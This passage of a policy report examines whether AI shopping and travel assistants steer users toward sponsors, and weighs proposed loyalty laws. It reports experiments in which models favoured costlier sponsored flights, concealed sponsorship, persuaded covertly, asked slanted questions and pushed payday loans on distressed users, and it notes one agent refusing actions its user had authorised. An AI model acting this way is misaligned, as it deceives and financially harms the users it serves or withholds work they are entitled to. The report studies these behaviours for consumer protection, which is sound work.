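Seven cases are not enough to rank these causes, because the places also differ in ways the table doesn't list, such as their courts, pension systems and dominant sellers, and because they influenced one another. Massachusetts acted because the SEC did not, and New Jersey cited the federal agencies when it gave up. The cases can disprove sweeping claims, such as that an industry will always defeat a strict duty, but they can't show what would have happened if Congress had given the Labor Department clear authority over IRAs. Firms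 would then have had a weaker case in court, but they might have fought harder in Congress.

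## Do AI agents favour the companies that run them?

AI models often favour a sponsor when the company running them asks them to, even if the sponsored product costs about twice as much. There is much less evidence about the assistants people actually use. Several providers openly take money from companies whose products their assistants show. This gives the providers a reason to steer users, as brokers have, but researchers have not established how often they do so.

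### How do consumer agents earn money?

Consumer agents have five main sources of income. The table separates what is documented about each from the steering that a user might suspect.

| Source of income | Documented | Suspected but not established |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans carry no ads | Little reason for suspicion |
| Advertising | ChatGPT shows ads below its answers; Alexa shows them inside shopping conversations | Ads change ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI denies; Alexa talks users into sponsored products |
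| Merchant fees | Hotels pay travel sites commissions at different rates | Travel sites' assistants push the hotels that pay most |
| Affiliate commissions | Some tools return paid links to the agents that use them | Agents pass these links on without telling the user |
| The provider's own goods | Amazon runs both a shop and a shopping assistant | The assistant favours Amazon's own products |

A provider that charges for subscriptions is in roughly the position of an adviser who charges the client a fee. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared companies' official positions and found that Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads, advertisers' influence and unrequested product placements.

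OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on February 9, 2026, and had expanded them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only users on the Free and low-cost Go plans see ads, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages. Lurie and colleagues found that ads appear in 10% to 14% of sessions in which people ask for product recommendations, as cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

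According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company picks ads partly by their relevance to the conversation and partly by how much advertisers bid, and may also draw on the user's past chats. OpenAI promises that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers. Outsiders can check where the ads appear, and the audit by Lurie and colleagues found them below the answer and separate from it, as OpenAI describes. It is much harder for outsiders to confirm that the answer itself doesn't depend on who advertises.

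Amazon includes sponsored products in its AI assistants' conversations with shoppers. In 2025 it announced that people who asked its Alexa+ assistant for product recommendations would get "a mix of organic and sponsored options", according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025). In May 2026 it combined Alexa+ with Rufus, a shopping assistant that more than 300 million customers had used in 2025, to create Alexa for Shopping. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) explains that advertisers' existing campaigns are automatically eligible to appear there. Advertisers also get "prompts", ads that open a conversation about a product when a shopper clicks them.

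Since June 2026, some Alexa+ ads have let users complete a purchase. A user who sees a Papa Johns ad can order a pizza without leaving the conversation, and Alexa may suggest her usual toppings (Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026)). The same assistant shows the ad, answers questions about the product and takes the order.

Payment affects which products Alexa for Shopping shows, but the sponsored products aren't necessarily worse. The research firm Marketplace Pulse examined 12,810 of the assistant's recommendations and found that 14.3% were sponsored listings, according to *Amazon Alexa for Shopping Doesn’t Care About Amazon Product Ranking*, a blog post by the marketing agency My Amazon Guy. Most of the sponsored products already ranked in ordinary search results without payment.

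Amazon could also favour its own products without any advertiser paying for it. British investment platforms favoured their own funds, so it is reasonable to suspect Amazon of doing the same, but showing it would require separate evidence.

Merchant fees are the closest match to a broker's commission. Travel sites such as Booking and Expedia earn more from some hotels than from others, and many now give advice through a conversational assistant, as Liu (2026) notes in *TourMart*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have also built ways to buy products through their assistants, and a company that completes a sale can charge the merchant for it.

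Affiliate links can reach an agent without its provider's knowledge. Agents often call on outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and the tool's operator may add links that earn it a commission when the user buys. Pouryousef, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) looked for such ads in November 2026 on 101,363 public servers that offer tools to agents. They found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%, though the true share may be higher because they could not test servers that require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried a clear "sponsored" label, so even an honest agent could repeat a paid recommendation as if it were neutral.

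### Will a model favour a sponsor if asked?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Companies usually give a model background instructions, called a *system prompt*, which the user doesn't see. In this one, the researchers told the model that the site earned commissions from certain airlines and asked it to prioritise them. They worded the request as a suggestion so that the model could decline. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose sponsors at random in each trial, so an airline's reputation could not explain the results.

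Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. The newer models varied widely:

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The experiment tested models instructed to favour sponsors, not the assistants that companies offer. It doesn't show that any travel site gives its assistant such instructions, and OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The models varied widely in how far they followed the instructions, so obedience isn't inevitable. Even if the models that favoured sponsors were being obedient rather than disloyal, a provider chooses both the model and the instructions.

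Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). The amount the company would earn had less effect on their recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

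Human brokers seem to behave differently, since they sold more of the annuities that paid them more. Much of Reg BI's approach to conflicts works by changing what the individual seller stands to gain. A model earns no commission, so its instructions and training matter more, and that approach has little effect on it unless the provider trains it to raise revenue.

In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had favoured sponsors least among the newer models in the first test, failed to disclose it almost every time.

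These figures on concealment are rough because Wu and colleagues used another model to judge the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three judges assess the same 1,000 replies, estimates of how often the replies concealed a sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. The judges' estimates of how often models recommended the sponsored flight in the main test ranged from 47% to 71%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many models favour sponsors.

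### Do people notice, and do labels help?

Steering matters only if people follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five AI models.

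The last column gives the average share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
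| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Merely putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference compared with search, but telling the model to persuade people almost tripled the share who chose a sponsored book.

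This suggests that the wording of an assistant's advice matters more than where it places a paid product. ChatGPT's ads look more like placement than persuasion, because they appear below the answer and OpenAI says they don't affect it. Alexa's ads are harder to classify, because Amazon describes its sponsored prompts as a "virtual product expert" that helps shoppers decide.

The models wrote more about the sponsored books and matched them to the reader's tastes, while raising doubts about the other books or describing them flatly. They rarely invented facts to sell a book, so a rule against false claims would not cover most of what they did. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model had played down the alternatives. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so this doesn't prove that the tactic caused the choice.

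The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The labels may still have helped somewhat, since a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range from a small increase to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of participants would have chosen a sponsored book. As with human advisers, disclosure seems a poor substitute for limiting the sales pitch.

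The experiment shows less clearly whether the persuasion hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the model had persuaded were about as likely to keep theirs as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and participants expected to get theirs free. Someone choosing an insurance policy or a retirement product would have much more to lose from being steered, and might also be more careful.

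### Can users protect themselves?

One sentence from the user can undo much of the steering. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They then added one of four short instructions to the user's request. The percentages are how often the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
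|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last instruction worked best, but it nearly tells the model which flight to pick, since the unsponsored flight was always cheaper. It would be less useful for choosing between two annuities when the more expensive one includes a guarantee. The instruction to ignore sponsorship is better evidence that users can protect themselves, because it removed most of the effect without telling the model what to choose.

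Users would have to know to add such a sentence. In the book experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the model tried to persuade them without labels. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much extra a sponsored product can cost, as such services did for flights.

Their exception is harmful products. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. A user in financial distress then asked for help. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. In a similar test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

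Maier and colleagues did not try their protective sentences in this test, so the sentences might have helped here too. They argue instead that someone in distress cannot shop around. That is plausible, and it also fits financial advice, where the people who most need help are often the least able to judge it.

### Steering through the choice of question

An agent can steer a user before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, which he scores out of ten on three features. Suppose that pair B is the sponsored one:

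| Feature | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 |
| A third feature, such as sound | 9 | 4 |

The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends B to both. B is the right choice for the first shopper, who cares most about comfort. The second shopper cares far more about the third feature, which the assistant never asked about, and would have been much better off with A.

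Li tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. One model asked a question, and a second model, which did not know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. When the question was neutral, the second model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up with a worse product, and none with a better one.

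A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale but told the model to stay helpful, had no effect. Models may therefore be less likely to steer users in this way than to favour a sponsor's flight. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and Li's had no human participants.

Even so, this kind of steering would be hard to catch. Another model checked 20 of the one-sided conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the bias only when it also checked whether the question put to the shopper covered the real trade-off between the products. A human seller could steer a saver the same way in a rollover, by asking whether she would like a guaranteed income but not how much she would pay for it.

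### How can anyone test an agent's loyalty?

To detect steering, a tester has to know what the agent would have recommended without the payment. Liu built TourMart to make that comparison for travel assistants. It shows a simulated traveller the same hotel and flight package twice, once with a message from a model that Liu told to maximise commission, and once with a plain statement of the package's price, commission and extras. The test counts it as steering if the traveller accepts the package only after the model's message.

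In 143 such pairs, the commission-seeking message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points when one model played the traveller. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance, but a larger follow-up found a similar, statistically significant increase.

Liu acknowledges that these numbers don't predict how real customers would behave. A fixed formula decided whether the simulated traveller accepted, and Liu tested only borderline packages, where a message could plausibly change the decision. Because the package stayed the same, the test also can't detect an assistant that steers travellers by choosing which hotel to offer.

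*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), written for a Stanford research project on loyal agents, checks whether an agent keeps explicit promises. Greenwood gave a small model, GPT-4o mini, a contract that required it to put the user first and stay within its authority, then ran it through 47 situations. Another model judged that the agent had behaved properly in 33 of 40 consumer cases and all 7 business ones. In some notable failures, the agent was too cautious and refused to do things the user had already authorised.

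Only three of the 47 cases tested whether a vendor's payment influenced the agent. The agent passed all three, but three cases are far too few to show that it is loyal. The result also depends on the contract. In the consumer terms that Greenwood reviewed, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, no company expressly accepts a duty of loyalty.

Telling a model to be loyal may not be enough, either. Wu and colleagues also instructed models to act only in the customer's interest while leaving the sponsorship in place. This worked for many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A provider would therefore have to test whether its instructions work.

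Testing the assistants that consumers use is harder still. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, using both the public websites and the versions offered to software developers. When they asked the same question both ways within a second, the two answers shared on average only 12% of the websites displayed as sources for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Researchers often test the developer versions because they are easier to control, but the results may not apply to what consumers see.

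For more than a quarter of the questions, the same assistant also called a product "best" in some attempts but not in others. A single suspicious recommendation is therefore weak evidence that an assistant favours the company that runs it.

The researchers did not test whether payments affected the answers. They found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. This may be harmless if the preference is honest, but it makes ChatGPT's answers more like a sales pitch than a list of search results is, so any hidden bias could have more influence.

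Outside researchers also can't switch a company's commissions on and off to see what changes, as the provider or an auditor with its cooperation could. In the European Union, ChatGPT has faced requirements for independent audits and researchers' access to data since the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026.

### Illustration: commissions on hotel bookings

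In a hypothetical test, a travel company's assistant handles 800 similar bookings. One hotel pays the company a commission on a randomly chosen half of them and nothing on the rest. Everything else stays the same.

| | With commission | Without commission |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 400 | 400 |
| Travellers who chose the hotel | 128 | 80 |
| Share | 32% | 20% |

The commission raised the hotel's share by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18 points. Because the company assigned the commission at random, the only other likely explanation for the gap is chance. The whole interval is well above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

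Suppose each steered traveller pays $60 more than she otherwise would and gets nothing extra. The average cost is then 0.12 × $60 = $7.20 per booking, or $72 million over ten million bookings. If the true gap is at the low or high end of the interval, the total is about $36 million or $108 million. The loss is smaller if the hotel she is steered to is better than the alternatives.

A test with 400 bookings in each group would miss weaker steering. The company could not tell a 3-point gap from chance, but a gap that size would still cost travellers $18 million over ten million bookings. The company would need several thousand bookings in each group to detect it reliably.

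The test also can't show which travellers were harmed. Of the 128 who chose the hotel when it paid a commission, about 80 would probably have chosen it anyway. The other 48 or so overpaid by $60 each, but neither the travellers nor the company could tell which ones had.

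## What loyalty duties have been proposed for AI agents?

The most detailed American proposal is a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, which would forbid an AI agent from benefiting at its user's expense. As drafted, it would probably let the agent's provider take a commission if that doesn't raise the user's price. A Stanford institute has proposed obligations modelled on ERISA, and Consumer Reports is working with Stanford researchers on a voluntary approach. Ordinary law already requires human agents to be loyal to the people they act for, but it probably doesn't require the same of software or the companies that run it.

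### Why ordinary agency law does not settle the question

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, treats every such agent as a fiduciary. An agent may not take a material benefit from the other side of a deal without the principal's consent, even if the principal loses nothing. For example, a purchasing manager who accepts a secret payment from a supplier has broken the rule even if the supplier's price was the best available, and a court can make him hand over the money.

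Software can't be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some statutes use the word more loosely. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which almost every state has adopted, recognises contracts that people make through "electronic agents". This helps make a purchase valid but gives nobody a duty of loyalty to the buyer.

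The provider is a legal person, so it could in principle be the user's agent. Both sides would have to agree that the provider acts for her and under her control. A user chooses what to ask for but has little control over a company that serves millions. None of the four companies whose consumer terms Greenwood reviewed expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. But courts look past a contract's labels to what the parties did, and a provider that chooses a flight, takes payment and books it looks a lot like a travel agent. Until courts decide such cases, a provider can plausibly argue that it only sold the user a tool.

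### What scholars say about loyal software

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law to describe the problem without assuming that this law already applies to AI agents. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, has discretion over how to carry out a task, and may serve interests other than the user's. People usually control human agents by rewarding them, watching them and suing them. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that acts very fast and whose decisions are hard to explain. The flight-booking experiments support his doubt about rewards, since the size of the commission barely changed what the models recommended. He wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' actions visible and settle who is liable for them.

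Computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai compared their fields' ideas of an agent in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). Both fields have thought hard about how an agent should act on incomplete instructions, but computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. A disloyal agent could correctly interpret a request for a cheap flight and still recommend a sponsor's more expensive one.

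The word "agent" may lead people to trust the software too much. Job titles such as "financial advisor" misled many of the people RAND surveyed. "Agent" is even more confusing because it has a legal meaning, and providers use it for products that may not fit that meaning. A human agent may not represent the customer either, since insurance agents often represent the insurer.

In an older proposal, from 2016, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that some online companies that hold people's data should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. He reasoned that users, much like the clients of doctors and lawyers, depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't check how the companies use what they learn. Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats put a version of this into the Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, but Congress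 didn't pass it.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when users reveal more and stay online longer. Unlike doctors, Facebook made its money by selling advertisers access to the people it was supposed to serve. Any duty of loyalty strict enough to change much would therefore threaten its whole business. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the power of dominant companies.

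The objection about shareholders seems the weakest. Directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, as Balkin replied, and many investment advisers are fiduciaries despite having shareholders. The objection about business models is harder to answer, but it applies to some AI providers much more than others. A company that earns its money from advertising or merchant fees has the conflict that Khan and Pozen described, while one that sells subscriptions can promise loyalty and keep its income.

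### The AI AGENT Act's progress in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and invited comments from experts and the public (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). He introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. The official record lists Warner as the only sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). An earlier Warner bill, on switching between online services, had both a Republican and a Democratic co-sponsor (U.S. Senate, *S. 1634*, 2025).

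The introduced bill appears to be close to the June draft. Both are 25 pages long and cite the same federal statutes. An account of S. 5051 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main duties, ban on waivers, registration system and penalties. Warner may still have changed some clauses, and the firm may have based part of its account on the draft, because its closing lines refer to a possible "formal introduction of the bill".

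The bill was still before the committee when the firm wrote in July. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked one of Warner's AI bills. The headline's phrase "AI safety bill" fits his Secure AI Development Act, which deals with testing advanced models, better than it fits the AI AGENT Act. If Congress doesn't pass S. 5051 before its current two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

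### Who does the bill cover?

Much of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, is about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to let users send AI agents of their choice to shop, post and manage accounts for them. The platforms could be shops, social networks, personal finance services or AI services, so a popular AI assistant might have to allow other companies' agents to use it.

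In the draft, a *custodial user agent* is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The company that operates or offers it is the *custodial user agent provider*. Someone who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, and would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a platform's new interface.

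An agent that deals only with small hotels' own websites would fall outside the bill. It is less clear whether the bill would cover an assistant that recommends a product and leaves the user to buy it. The loyalty clause applies when an agent accesses or manages things such as a user's accounts or "electronic commerce decisions". A provider could argue that its assistant managed nothing because the user made the decision. In the flight and book experiments, the models steered people through recommendations alone, so this reading would exclude much of the steering that researchers have found. Brokers and the Labor Department spent years arguing over a similar line between selling and advising.

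Davis Wright Tremaine also noticed that the bill assumes agents will enter a platform through a separate interface, but some agents take over the user's browser and visit the site as if they were the user. Because the bill requires registration only as a condition of using the interface, the provider of a browser agent might never have to register. It could still owe the duties, but the threat of losing its registration would not deter it from breaching them.

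### Loyalty, care and data

Senator Mark Warner's office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes a "duty of loyalty", and the office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) promises agents that act in users' best interests. The June draft contains neither phrase, nor the word "fiduciary". Its duties are a list of things that the agent must or must not do:

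- It may not deal with the user's accounts or purchases in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- It must reasonably protect her data, and may collect, use or share the data only as needed for the tasks she has delegated. Advertising, profiling and sale of the data are all off limits.
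- It must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request.
- It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without her specific permission, and the second agent would owe her the same duties.

The duty of care resembles ERISA's prudent person standard. That standard is awkward for software, because an agent can compare a thousand hotels in seconds but misread a date that a traveller would get right. The FTC or a court would have to decide whether to hold an agent to a higher standard than a person on tasks it does better, and to a lower one on tasks it does worse.

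The limits on data may affect providers' income more than the loyalty clause does. OpenAI may use a person's past chats to choose ads in ChatGPT, which a covered agent could not do. The draft might even rule out ads based only on the current request, because the request is also information the user has provided. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office seems more permissive about advertising than the draft, since it lists contextual advertising, which doesn't depend on tracking or profiling people, among the ways a provider could earn money.

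Users could not waive any of these duties by contract, by accepting terms of service or through "any form of user consent". The draft is stricter here than the Advisers Act, under which a client who understands a conflict can agree to it. A provider also couldn't lower what users may reasonably expect by writing terms that are inconsistent with the duties. The ban on waivers would be valuable for consumer software, since few people read the terms before accepting them.

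The draft is stronger on waivers than on other ways a provider could avoid responsibility. It places the duties on the custodial user agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider if they form a pattern or practice. A provider with sensible procedures might therefore escape a penalty for a single serious failure. The clause on removing providers from the register seems stricter, because it covers any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, but Senator Mark Warner's office explains it as a power to remove providers with repeated violations.

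### Registration, certification and enforcement

The FTC could let providers register by *self-attestation*, declaring for themselves that they meet the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly require an agent to wait for that evaluation, so the agent might have access to people's shopping and financial accounts for six months before anyone else has checked its provider's claims. A long review before launch would protect those users better, but it would favour large companies that can withstand the delay, and one of the bill's aims is to help small companies compete.

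Certification would give providers a stronger position. An approved body would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and periodically check whether agents met them. The FTC would have to presume that a certified provider complied, although it could rebut that presumption with evidence. Biometric Update noted that this is less than a complete safe harbour. But disloyalty can be hard to prove, as the experiments on steering showed, so the presumption could protect a provider whose agent favours sponsors in ways that the periodic checks miss.

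The certifiers would have conflicts of interest too. The draft bars a body that gets most of its revenue from any one provider or platform, but a body that gets a third from each of three providers would qualify, even though all its revenue would come from companies it judges. A strict certifier could also lose business to a lenient one.

Much of the infrastructure this would require doesn't exist yet. Agents would need reliable ways to prove who they are and whom they represent, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days to identify or write the technical standards. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggested that Warner probably began with a discussion draft because these prerequisites, which include privacy and security protections, are missing.

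The FTC would enforce the Act by treating each violation as a breach of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. In setting a fine, it would count every affected user as a separate violation. That could make widespread steering very expensive, but the affected users may be difficult to count, since even a randomised test like the hypothetical one on hotel bookings can't identify them.

The draft creates no private right of action, so a user could complain to the FTC but could not sue the provider under the Act. The omission looks deliberate, because Senator Mark Warner's office says another bill in the same package gives a private right of action to survivors of child sexual abuse whose images AI systems have used, but lists none for the AI AGENT Act. The draft overrides state law only where the two are inconsistent, which leaves room for claims under state consumer law.

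The bill also doesn't specify who bears some ordinary losses. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. If the agent went beyond what she authorised, the bill doesn't specify whether she, the hotel, the booking platform or the provider should pay. It also doesn't specify when an agent's mistake binds her to the purchase.

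### Would it catch a commission?

Suppose a user asks an agent to book her a comfortable hotel room for one night. Hotels pay the agent's provider a commission of 10% if the agent chooses them, and the user doesn't know this. The agent could face three different choices:

| Hotel that pays commission | Hotel that pays none | Provider receives | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $170, equally good | $20 | $30 |
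| $180 | $180, equally good | $18 | None visible |
| $180, farther from her meeting | $180, closer to it | $18 | Time and inconvenience |

If the agent books the hotel that pays each time, the June draft's wording causes trouble even for the first booking, which looks like an easy case. The draft forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The user loses $30, but the $20 goes to the provider, which the draft defines separately from the agent. The agent is only software, so read literally, the clause bans a benefit that the agent can't receive.

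A court would have good reasons to avoid that reading, which would leave the clause with almost no effect. Another part of the draft allows "a custodial user agent" to file a complaint with the FTC, which suggests that the drafters sometimes used the term for the company. But a provider's lawyers could reply that the section on duties distinguishes the agent from the provider, and that courts normally assume lawmakers use different terms for different things. Adding the words "or its provider" would settle the question. The draft also omits benefits to third parties, which a full duty of loyalty would cover. For example, an agent might favour hotels owned by its provider's sister company without earning the provider anything.

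In the first case, the provider would probably violate the rest of the clause anyway. Paying $30 more for nothing is a reasonably foreseeable harm regardless of who benefits, and it isn't what a user would reasonably expect of an agent shopping for her.

The second booking is much more likely to be legal. The user gets an equally good room at the same price, so she suffers no obvious detriment or harm. Senator Mark Warner's office says even affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, are "potentially" acceptable as long as the agent hasn't subordinated the user's interests to its own. The sponsor therefore appears to accept commissions of this kind. The office's explanation doesn't bind a court, but nothing in the draft clearly contradicts it.

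The user could still argue that a person who relies on an agent reasonably expects it not to take hidden payments. If the FTC agreed, it could write detailed rules that require providers to disclose commissions. But the draft itself does not expressly require disclosure. The agent must record the actions it takes for her, but a payment between the hotel and the provider may not count as one of those actions.

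Under other standards, a human agent would need the user's consent to keep the $18, an investment adviser would need her informed consent, and an ERISA fiduciary would need an exemption. Even a broker under Reg BI would have to disclose the conflict. So for commissions that cause no visible loss, a bill that its sponsor calls fiduciary-like may require less than Reg BI's best interest standard.

The user may also have lost money, since a hotel willing to pay $18 for a booking might have given her $18 off if the agent had asked. Agency law deals with this by treating a secret commission as the principal's money. If providers had to pass commissions on to users, they would have no reason to favour one hotel over another, but they would also lose the income that pays for free agents. A simpler rule would let them keep a flat fee that is the same for every hotel.

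The third booking shows why "detriment" is a problem in practice. The hotel is less convenient, but it may have a larger room or better reviews, so the provider can say that the agent was weighing those benefits against convenience. The FTC would have to show that the commission changed the agent's choice, which it could do across thousands of bookings but rarely for one. A rule that limited the payment itself would not require the FTC to show what each user lost.

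### The Stanford HAI proposal

In August 2026, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) proposed four obligations, modeled on ERISA, that would apply first in high-stakes sectors. Unlike the loyalty clause in Warner's draft, ERISA's ban on conflicted pay applies whether or not the saver lost money. A similar rule for AI agents would cover the $18 commission in the second booking.

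Exemptions like ERISA's would also let a regulator approve flat fees quickly, allow some commissions on conditions and refuse others. But the Labor Department's exemptions took years to write and became the main target of its opponents. The five-part test also shows that a strict duty achieves little when many sellers fall outside it. A provider might escape a duty for AI agents by describing its agent's advice as information.

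The evidence supports starting with high-stakes sectors. Steering someone towards a predatory loan can do far more damage than selling them a slightly worse hotel room, and the sponsored-loan experiments suggest that models will do it if told to. Starting there would also limit the harm from a badly designed rule. But a general-purpose agent doesn't stay in one sector. A user might ask it to plan a holiday and then to find a way to pay for it, which could lead to a loan. The duty would then have to begin mid-conversation, much as a saver's protection can change partway through a rollover. It would be simpler to apply the duty to any agent that handles a high-stakes task and keep it in force until that task is finished.

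### Voluntary loyalty

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and researchers at Stanford run a project called Loyal Agents. They are trying to define what loyalty would mean in practice and to build agents that meet that standard, without waiting for a law. The project produced Greenwood's tests of whether an agent keeps its promises.

A promise in a contract can have legal force, which is why the Labor Department relied on one in 2016. If a provider promised loyalty in its terms of service and broke that promise, a user might sue for breach of contract, and the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive. But a company that makes the promise voluntarily can choose weaker wording, send disputes to arbitration or drop the promise when it next updates its terms. Companies that depend on commissions also have the least reason to make one.

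The project may be more useful for supplying tests than for replacing a duty. Warner's certification bodies would need published standards and a way to check agents against them, and the FTC would need the same things to challenge a certificate. The tests would have to focus much more on payments than Greenwood's first set did.

### The proposals compared

The Stanford HAI row gives ERISA's own rules where they show what following that model would mean.

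| Proposal | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Conflicts of interest | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information fiduciaries (Balkin) | Online companies that hold personal data | Users entrusting their data to the company | Company may not use data against users; advertising can continue | Left to lawmakers |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | The agent; its provider must take reasonable measures | User authorises the agent to deal with a large platform | Gains at the user's expense banned; other commissions apparently allowed, with no express duty to disclose | FTC |
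| Stanford HAI | Under ERISA: whoever advises for pay or controls the money | Work in a high-stakes sector | Under ERISA: banned unless exempted | Under ERISA: a regulator, and plan members through the courts |
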